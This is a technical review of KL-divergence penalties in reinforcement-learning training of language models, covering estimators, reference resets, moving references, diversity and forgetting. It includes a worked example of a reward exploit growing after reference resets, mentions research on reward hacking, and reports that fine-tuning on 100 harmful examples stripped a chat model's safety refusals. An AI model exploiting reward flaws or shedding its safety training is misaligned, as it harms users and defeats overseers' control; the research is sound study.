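Large training systems often generate text and update weights at the same time, so the samples come from a policy several updates old. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested how the KL penalty affects this kind of training. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown with samples from policies 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Responses could be up to 4,096 tokens, β was 0.005, and runs lasted up to 350 steps.

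| KL term | Training with lagging samples |
|---|---|
| None | Unstable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Unstable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |
| k1 in the reward | Stable |

Qwen2.5-7B, trained on MATH using Dr. GRPO with a lag of 10 updates, showed the same pattern. The model trained with k1 in the reward also did better on every evaluation than the one trained with k3 in the loss. Like RLOO, Dr. GRPO doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation.

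None of the four versions gives the exact gradient of the KL when the samples come from an older policy, so a correct gradient can't explain the stability. More likely, the penalty for diverging from a fixed model makes the policy change more slowly. The policy then stays closer to the one that generated the samples, so their rewards remain relevant to it.

The KL penalty lowers performance in long reasoning runs too. The paper notes, citing earlier work by Bartoldson and colleagues, that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap between runs with and without the penalty.

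### Resetting the reference

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, makes the most detailed case for keeping the penalty in long runs. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote chains of reasoning, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They report training for "hundreds of thousands of steps", which took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

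The loss included a KL penalty, estimated with k3 and weighted by β = 0.0001. The team observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training progressed, which made updates smaller. To counter this, they used hard resets, copying a recent version of the policy into the reference and restarting the optimiser's internal statistics. They had no fixed schedule for resets, and did them when KL spiked suddenly or when validation scores fell significantly or stopped improving.

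| Run | Change at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four task types, context of about 8,000 tokens | Validation scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores improved while response length stayed stable |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks added | Length suddenly rose, as the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
| 4–5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | Length fell slightly, then scores levelled off |
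| 6–7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores and length rose again |
| 8 | Context of 16,000 tokens, 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

The report gives average gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Its evaluation section gives slightly different values for some of these. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of marker and failed even simple puzzles.

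The clearest evidence for the reset comes from comparing runs 1 and 2. When the team extended run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, while run 2, which had the same settings plus a reset, kept improving. But the reset changed both the reference and the optimiser's statistics. Because β was so small, restarting the optimiser may account for much of the recovery. Later resets often came with new data, rewards or sampling settings, so they are even weaker evidence for the effect of changing the reference alone.

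*Scaling Up RL* attributes its disagreement with *DAPO* over the KL penalty to the starting model. It argues that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, and that the penalty is still useful for a model that already reasons coherently, because such a model has more to lose. The two papers fit this explanation, since *DAPO* started from a base model and *Scaling Up RL* from a distilled reasoning model. The results of Yao and colleagues fit it less neatly, because the penalty helped one base model and hurt another.

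### What a reset does to the curve

Resetting the reference model to the current policy returns the KL to zero. The penalty's gradient is also zero at that point and stays small until the policy moves away from the new reference. Over a run with several resets, the KL curve is a sawtooth and does not show how far the policy is from the original model.

For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the values reached before each reset can't simply be added up. Suppose eight stages each end 0.01 nats per token from their own reference. If every stage moves the policy in the same direction, the KL from the original reference is 8² × 0.01 = 0.64 nats per token. If the directions are unrelated, it is about 0.08, and if later stages undo earlier ones, it could be close to zero.

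Resetting the reference to the current policy also weakens the penalty's protection against unwanted behaviour. If the policy reaches the optimum for a KL(π‖π_ref) penalty and becomes the new reference, the next stage multiplies its probabilities by exp(reward/β) again. After i such stages, the result is the same as training against the original reference with a penalty coefficient of β/i.

The next table follows the earlier exploit through one reset with β = 0.1, treating each response as a single choice. The reference produced this exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit scored 1 point above the rest.

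| | Share of responses with the exploit | KL to the current reference | KL to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 1 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| After the reset | 2.2% | 0 | 0.19 |
| End of stage 2 | 99.8% | 3.8 | 13.8 |

The two peaks in the log are 0.19 and 3.8 nats, which add up to less than a third of the true total. A team that resets the reference therefore needs a second curve, measured against the original model. It doesn't have to keep that model in memory during training, because it can save sampled responses at intervals, with the policy's log-probabilities, and score them later with the original model.

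*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested the β/i equivalence in preference-based training. One set of runs reset the reference in each iteration, and another kept the original reference but lowered the coefficient to β/i. The β/i schedule clearly beat a fixed β, but resets did better than both. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous iteration, which a lower β doesn't do. More training steps between resets gave a better trade-off between KL and true reward.

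### A reference that follows the policy

Instead of resetting the reference in jumps, a program can move it gradually. In the method of Zhang and Ba, the reference is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. Every 10 steps, the program sets

reference weights = 0.99 × reference weights + 0.01 × policy weights.

If the policy moves at a steady speed, the reference trails it by about 100 reference updates, or 1,000 training steps. The KL penalty, with β = 0.001, then limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it ends up from the starting model.

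If a policy moves steadily in one direction, its KL to a fixed reference grows with the square of the number of steps, while its KL to the moving reference levels off at about the value that the fixed-reference curve had at step 1,000. A flat KL curve against the moving reference therefore means that the policy is still changing at a constant speed.

Zhang and Ba also derive when this arrangement is stable. Let α be the learning rate, η the averaging factor (0.99 here) and λ the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. The gap between policy and reference changes smoothly if αβλ is at most η, and oscillates but settles if αβλ is between η and 1 + η. Above 1 + η, the penalty overshoots by more at every step. The derivation assumes that the gradient and the Fisher matrix change very slowly. It also uses plain gradient steps, but the experiments used Adam, which rescales each step.

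The mathematics runs started from the same 1.5B distilled model as those in *Scaling Up RL*. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Average of six tests | 43.0 | 50.3 | 52.8 |

The moving reference scored highest on all six tests, but its average gain over GRPO was only 2.5 points. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, so the policy didn't gain accuracy by narrowing its range of solutions.

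In the search experiments described earlier, WARP scored 10.6%, about a third of GRPO's average. WARP is an older method with a moving reference, and it penalises the KL of the whole response. Zhang and Ba conclude that long reasoning needs a per-token penalty. Their conclusion conflicts with the better results for k1 in the reward in *A Comedy of Estimators*, though the two papers differ in models, tasks and algorithms.

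*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the reference to match the current policy at regular intervals. Its reward favours short reasoning, and a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The KL penalty against this moving reference prevents a sudden collapse but lets answers get shorter over time.

### What each shape has accompanied

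*Closing the Loop* (2026), a guide to training models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, reports a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The KL to the reference grew steadily from 0.013 over the first 20 steps to 0.084 over the last 20, while the gradient norm stayed near 0.6. If these KL values are per token, 0.084 amounts to 17 nats over a 200-token answer, far more than the few nats that learning strictly needs.

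Steady KL growth doesn't show that training is succeeding. In Gao and colleagues' preference-based runs, the KL grew in the same way before and after true quality peaked. Checkable rewards make such a decline in quality less likely but don't rule it out, because the policy can still overfit its training problems. *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often correlated little with accuracy on validation problems.

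With a fixed reference, the KL levels off when the gradients of the reward and the penalty balance. In Zhang and Ba's equations, the policy's distance from the reference at that point is proportional to 1/β, and the KL to 1/β². Halving β would therefore quadruple the KL at the plateau, as long as the drift is small and the reward's gradient stays the same. The KL can also stop growing because the policy already solves most of its training problems, so a plateau doesn't prove that the penalty is limiting the KL. Lowering β briefly would distinguish the two cases, since the KL would start to rise again only if the penalty was limiting it.

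A higher KL plateau can accompany better results. *GRPO-λ* (2025), which changes how GRPO assigns credit to tokens, reached higher accuracy on the training problems than GRPO. Its KL to the reference model was also higher but stayed stable throughout.

*Scaling Up RL* reports unexpected KL spikes alongside stalled improvement and treats them as a reason to reset. *What Broke & Why* interprets spikes as a sign that the policy is changing abruptly or exploiting the reward. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) describes a run in which the cause was less serious. The KL fluctuated once responses reached the 2,048-token limit, then settled as the responses became shorter and more accurate.

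The GRPO-λ runs avoided an explosion in KL by clipping advantages below −0.1 to −0.1. A negative advantage lowers the probabilities of the tokens in a bad response, and their log-probabilities have no lower limit. Repeated updates like this shift probability to other tokens whether or not they are better, which can quickly move the policy far from the reference.

A spike that appears in k3 but not in k1 may come from a single token and not from drift.

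*Closing the Loop* describes a run on MATH in which the KL reached only 0.003 and the gradient norm stayed near 0.1. The policy hardly changed, and the guide recommends treating such values as an early sign that the run is unlikely to help. In four more runs, with a learning rate of 10^-6, the KL was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. In *DAPO*, a much larger model improved greatly with the same learning rate, so a learning rate that works in one set-up may leave the policy almost unchanged in another.

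When the KL is 0.0002 nats per token, k1 would need about a million tokens to estimate it to within 10%, so k3 is the better choice for values this small. If the logged KL is exactly zero after several updates, the program may not be computing it at all, or it may be updating the reference together with the policy.

### Thresholds that don't carry over

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) sets a default maximum of about 0.5 for KL to the reference, beyond which the policy "has wandered too far". The guide describes its limits as starting points and advises readers to measure their own. It also recommends intervening if per-token entropy stays below 0.10 for about 10 steps. It estimates that the warning signs appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks, and describes entropy as the most predictive of them.

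The effect of a 0.5-nat KL limit depends on whether it applies per token or per response. A per-token limit would allow 2,000 nats over a 4,000-token response, and a policy could collapse long before reaching that. A per-response limit would be too strict for learning, because a policy that goes from solving half its problems to solving all of them needs a KL of at least 0.69 nats.

Hugging Face's range of 0 to 10 nats per response is too strict for long responses. Over 4,000 tokens, 10 nats is 0.0025 nats per token. If the successful GSM8K run's final value of 0.084 is per token, any answer longer than about 120 tokens would exceed 10 nats. The 0.01 limits in PPO-style libraries apply to a single update, not to total drift from the reference model.

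A KL limit from one run may not suit another, even in the same unit. Resetting the reference returns the curve to zero, a moving reference flattens it, and a different β moves the plateau. A policy also has to drift further to solve problems that the reference almost never solves. A more useful limit comes from earlier runs of the same recipe, measured with the same estimator and combined with other signals. *DAPO* used response length and validation accuracy together to judge whether a run was deteriorating, and *Scaling Up RL* tracked both alongside KL and entropy.

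### Does the penalty reduce diversity?

A KL penalty is often meant to keep a policy's responses varied, but researchers disagree about whether it does. The title of an ICLR 2026 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues states that KL-regularised reinforcement learning "is designed to mode collapse", which means concentrating on a few kinds of response. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, they found that how many kinds of response survive depends more on the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards relative to the reference model's probabilities than on the direction of the KL.

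The formulas for the best policy show how this can happen. Suppose the reference solves a problem by algebra in 9% of its responses and by geometry in 0.1%, and the rest are wrong. Both correct methods earn the same reward, so with a small β the best policy uses algebra 98.9% of the time and geometry 1.1%, which keeps the reference's ratio of 90 to 1. Geometry would become as common as algebra only if its reward were higher by β × log 90, or 0.45 at β = 0.1. A KL(π_ref‖π) penalty gives the same 90 to 1 ratio, because its formula also multiplies the probabilities of responses with equal rewards by the same factor.

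In theory, either penalty preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for equally good answers, however uneven those probabilities are. Without a penalty, nothing keeps them fixed, and random variation in sampling can eliminate the rarer answers.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes changing the objective by dividing the reward for each outcome by the policy's probability of producing it, so rare successes count for more. The best policy then gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward, which in the example would split the responses evenly between algebra and geometry. Preventing collapse no longer requires a KL penalty, and β only sets the balance between this even split and the reference model's distribution.

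Other results suggest that the direction of the KL penalty matters in practice. Li and colleagues blame the usual KL(π‖π_ref) penalty for lost abilities and replace it with one in the opposite direction. Zhang and Ba measured higher entropy for most of training when they penalised KL(π_ref‖π). In *Scaling Up RL*, entropy fell sharply early in training without intervention, and a KL penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the fall. The report describes this as a KL(π‖π_ref) penalty, but k3 in the loss normally reduces KL(π_ref‖π), so the result may support the view that penalising KL(π_ref‖π) protects diversity.

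Higher entropy isn't always better. On Qwen3-1.7B, Yao and colleagues got better results from KL(π‖π_ref) than from KL(π_ref‖π), which they suggest kept entropy higher than mathematical reasoning needs. On the 30B model, their own method gave higher final entropy than the usual penalty and lower drift, which they measured as "PPO-KL". That name usually refers to the size of an update, so the curve may not show the distance from the reference.

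### Relaxing the penalty on critical tokens

A uniform penalty can also discourage exploration at the few positions that decide the outcome. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a small language model learning a simple arithmetic task and identified "critical tokens" that had a large effect on the final result. Modifying the KL penalty to favour exploration on these tokens made reinforcement learning more efficient. They also found that the amount of earlier training affected how the model explored.

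Suppose the first operation in a 100-token solution determines whether the answer is right, and the reference model picks the right one 1% of the time. A policy that picks it half the time has a KL of 1.6 nats at that position. If nothing else changes, the average is 0.016 nats per token, and the logged average doesn't show that all the drift comes from one useful change. Relaxing the penalty at that position alone would keep it on the other 99 tokens, where drift has no benefit.

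The evidence so far comes from one small model on one simple task. Critical tokens are harder to identify in long reasoning, and a rule that exempts the wrong tokens from the KL penalty would also remove the penalty where the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward.

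## KL to the starting model as a predictor of forgetting

Training on one task can damage abilities that the task doesn't use, which is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a policy trained on mathematics might get worse at following formatting instructions. Benchmarks for every ability are slow to run and never complete, so a KL curve that predicted forgetting would be useful. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that KL to the starting model does predict it. The paper uses KL(π_ref‖π), where π_ref is the model before training, averaged over prompts from the new task. This is the reverse of the direction used in the usual training curve.

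### The evidence for the law

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Some copies learned by GRPO, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. The others learned by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which larger models wrote for mathematics and chemistry. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. The GRPO models lost almost no accuracy on these benchmarks, while the supervised models lost more the better they did on the new task.

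The team searched for a predictor of forgetting using a network small enough to train thousands of times. The network first learned to label pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, with any digit of the right parity counted as correct. It then trained further on the digits alone while the team tracked its accuracy on clothing. For each quantity tested as a predictor, the table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained.

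| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π_ref‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations | 0.55 |
| Change in weights, unscaled | 0.34 |

On the language models, KL(π_ref‖π) had an R² of 0.71, lower than on the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the KL and accuracy estimates. They published the comparison of predictors only for the small network, so the evidence that KL predicts forgetting better than the alternatives, and that one direction predicts it better than the other, comes from that network. There, the usual direction, KL(π‖π_ref), did nearly as well as KL(π_ref‖π).

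Two further tests on the small network support the idea that KL matters more than the training method. Supervised runs with two sets of arbitrary labels had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their forgetting fell on the same curve when plotted against KL. A supervised run whose labels preserved the starting network's relative probabilities for the correct digits forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

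### Why reinforcement learning stays closer

The proposed reason is that reinforcement learning trains only on text that the policy already produces. Rewards then shift probability among responses that are already likely under the policy, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls it towards text from another source. Reinforcement learning also differs in that it learns from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the two effects. GRPO and a version of it that ignored wrong answers both reached a given accuracy at a much lower KL than supervised fine-tuning or SimPO, a method that learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers. In this comparison, the lower KL came from training on the policy's own text rather than from using wrong answers.

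The same paper also proves that, among all policies that are always correct, the one with the lowest KL(π‖π_ref) keeps the reference's correct responses in their original proportions, and that policy gradients converge to the closest such policy the model can represent. The proof requires a condition on the set of possible policies that neural networks don't generally meet. The theorem also concerns KL(π‖π_ref), while the empirical law uses KL(π_ref‖π).

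The earlier problem, which the reference solves by algebra 9% of the time and by geometry 0.1% of the time, shows how much the direction matters. Two policies could both reach 99% accuracy on it. One keeps the reference's 90 to 1 ratio of algebra to geometry, and the other has learned from a geometry textbook and uses geometry 98% of the time. These figures are calculated from the definitions, treating each response as a single choice.

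| Policy | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly algebra | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Mostly geometry | 6.7 | 4.3 |

KL(π_ref‖π) is nearly the same in both cases, because 4.1 nats in each come from lowering the probability of wrong answers. That part grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Much of KL(π_ref‖π) on new-task prompts can therefore come from learning the task, so comparing two runs by it makes sense only when they perform about equally well on that task.

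### Later tests of the law

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured the same direction of KL on 100 evaluation examples for each of 18 runs. They trained two small models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown, using a larger model's correct answers, the starting model's own correct answers, or GRPO. Each cell below gives the KL, followed by the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks in percentage points.

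| Model and new task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |

GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest loss in every comparison, which replicates the main finding. Otherwise, KL predicted forgetting only loosely. In four of the six pairs of supervised runs, the one with the lower KL forgot more. A run with a KL of 3.0 lost 14 points in one setting, and a run with a KL of 70.6 lost nothing in another. Across all runs the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about a quarter of the variation. Among the six GRPO runs in the full table, the one with the highest KL forgot least. The relation mostly captures the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised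 fine-tuning, so it would be of little use to a team that uses only reinforcement learning.

The runs trained on the starting model's own answers also fit the theory poorly. Keeping only the starting model's correct responses is the selection that the theorem identifies as closest in KL, yet these runs drifted and forgot far more than GRPO. This is probably because they trained repeatedly on a few fixed texts per prompt, which makes those particular texts more likely. Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each epoch (each pass through the data) greatly reduced forgetting in supervised training.

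Results from 2026 are mixed:

- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) correlated per-token KL on the training data with forgetting in models that had learned new documents. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each used only six models, so a value would have to pass about 0.81 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance.
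- *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different distance between output distributions. Two models had drifts of 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one retained 83% of its earlier ability and the other 95%.
- *Denser $\neq$ Better* (2026) doesn't test the law. It takes it as an assumption and derives further results from it.

### A lower KL and worse scores

*RL's Razor* would predict that, of two runs with similar training, the one with the lower KL(π_ref‖π) keeps more of its general ability. An appendix to *A Comedy of Estimators* contains a counterexample. It compares two runs that train Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, one with k3 in the loss and one with k1 in the reward. At successive checkpoints, it measures KL(π_ref‖π) over whole responses on the MATH test problems and on college biology questions, which were not part of training.

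With k3 in the loss, KL(π_ref‖π) stayed lower and entropy was higher than with k1 in the reward, so by both measures the k3 run kept more of the starting model's variety. But it did worse on all five tests, including biology. The paper concludes that these metrics "do not directly explain the performance differences" and calls for further analysis.

This evidence comes from one model and one pair of settings, and the scores don't measure forgetting directly, because a policy can also improve on biology questions by learning to reason better. The comparison is also biased between the runs, because the k3 loss directly penalises KL(π_ref‖π) at each position and can lower it without protecting anything else. Even if this KL predicts forgetting when it isn't optimised, it may stop doing so when it becomes the training target.

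### Prompts outside the training set

The average KL on training prompts doesn't directly measure how far the policy has moved on other prompts. If a run on mathematics logs 0.002 nats per token, the KL on medical questions could be a tenth of that or a hundred times as much. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it directly penalizes divergence only on the prompts in the batch.

The law in *RL's Razor* depends on changes in the model's behavior on one kind of prompt carrying over to another. There is some evidence for this, at least in the small network, where the training steps that changed the KL most on digits also tended to point in a direction that raised the error on clothing. But Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism, and the effect presumably depends on how much the two tasks have in common.

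Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that KL on the current task is a usable proxy for forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO, and to 44.9 after supervised fine-tuning. Adding GRPO's usual KL penalty slowed learning in models of all three sizes, without a consistent gain in final accuracy.

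They also prove a bound that uses the old task's prompts. For a reward between 0 and 1, the loss of average reward on the old task is at most

√(KL/2),

where KL is the divergence per response between the old policy and the current one on old-task prompts. The proof goes through total variation distance, which is the same in both directions, so the bound holds for either direction of KL. The choice of prompts matters and the direction doesn't. Unfortunately the bound is useful only for very small drift. At 0.02 nats per response it limits the loss to 10 percentage points, and at 2 nats it allows a loss of 100. A policy with the 8 nats of the earlier long-response example could have lost everything or nothing.

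In the one comparison that Luo and colleagues report, lower KL on old tasks coincided with less forgetting. Their method, which protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, kept old-task KL well below that of GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Its final average accuracy across the five tasks was 67.3%, against 55.9% for GSPO.

A larger KL to the starting model doesn't always mean more forgetting, even when KL is measured on the retention tasks themselves. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), the reinforcement learning model had a larger KL(π_ref‖π) on these tasks than the supervised model but retained more of its earlier skills. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the starting model relied on for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised model. The study tested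 a single 3B model and ran the reinforcement learning on top of the supervised model, so the reinforcement learning model's KL includes any drift from the supervised stage.

### Where in the response the change sits

Averaging the KL over a response hides where the drift occurs, as with the critical tokens described earlier. The first few tokens, for example, may determine whether the model answers a question or declines it.

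Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the versions that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They computed the KL between the two versions' next-token distributions at every position in harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. For both model families, the KL was far higher over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mostly changed how a response begins.

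The same concentration appeared when supervised fine-tuning undid the safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples changed its output distributions most at the early token positions, and the share of harmful requests that it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. A small average KL would have been a poor predictor of that change. The experiment didn't involve reinforcement learning, but averaging KL over positions can hide a concentrated change there too.

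Later work shows that the distribution of KL over a response depends on the training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before answering. The trained model's KL from the untrained version is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which rewards reasoning about safety, reports a KL that stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and is very low on general ones, and concludes that general reasoning survived. Measuring the two prompt sets separately gives better evidence for this than a single average would, but only for the kinds of general prompt tested.

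### What a team would have to log

A KL curve is informative about forgetting only if it is measured on prompts from outside the training task. The prompts must also stay the same throughout the run, or a change in the curve may come from the prompts. They should be ones on which the starting model often shows the behaviours the team wants to keep. Suppose a team uses 500 such prompts, responses average 1,000 tokens, and the team measures KL every 50 training steps.

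| Measurement | Needed once | Needed at every checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 500 responses from the reference, with its log-probabilities | One pass of the policy over those responses |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | Nothing | 500 new responses from the policy, and a pass of the reference over them |
| Either one by position | Nothing | The same passes, with the values stored before averaging |

KL(π‖π_ref) takes more compute to estimate than KL(π_ref‖π). It needs 500 new responses every 50 steps, which add about 4% to the text the system generates when training batches contain 256 responses. Logging both is worthwhile because KL(π‖π_ref) responds more to new behaviour, and KL(π_ref‖π) to lost behaviour.

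The main problem with measuring KL by position is noise. At a drift of 0.005 nats, the average of k1 over 500 responses has a standard error of about 0.0045 at a single position, nearly as large as the drift. The exact sum over the vocabulary removes most of that noise, but storing the reference's distributions for 500,000 positions would take about 130 GB, so it is usually easier to reload the reference and run it again. Grouping positions, for example into tokens 1 to 10, 11 to 100 and the rest, also reduces the noise and uses fewer resources.

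Averages at later positions include only responses long enough to reach them, so the end of the curve reflects a different mix of prompts from the beginning. Because some words occur mainly at the start of answers, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of a token's position from the effect of the token itself. If the important change comes just before a decision or a final answer, as in *ShallowDefend*, counting positions from that point will show it more clearly than counting from the first token.

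None of these measurements measures whether one answer is better than another, so a team still has to score the policy on some of the held-out prompts. The KL is most useful on the held-out prompts that have no answer key.
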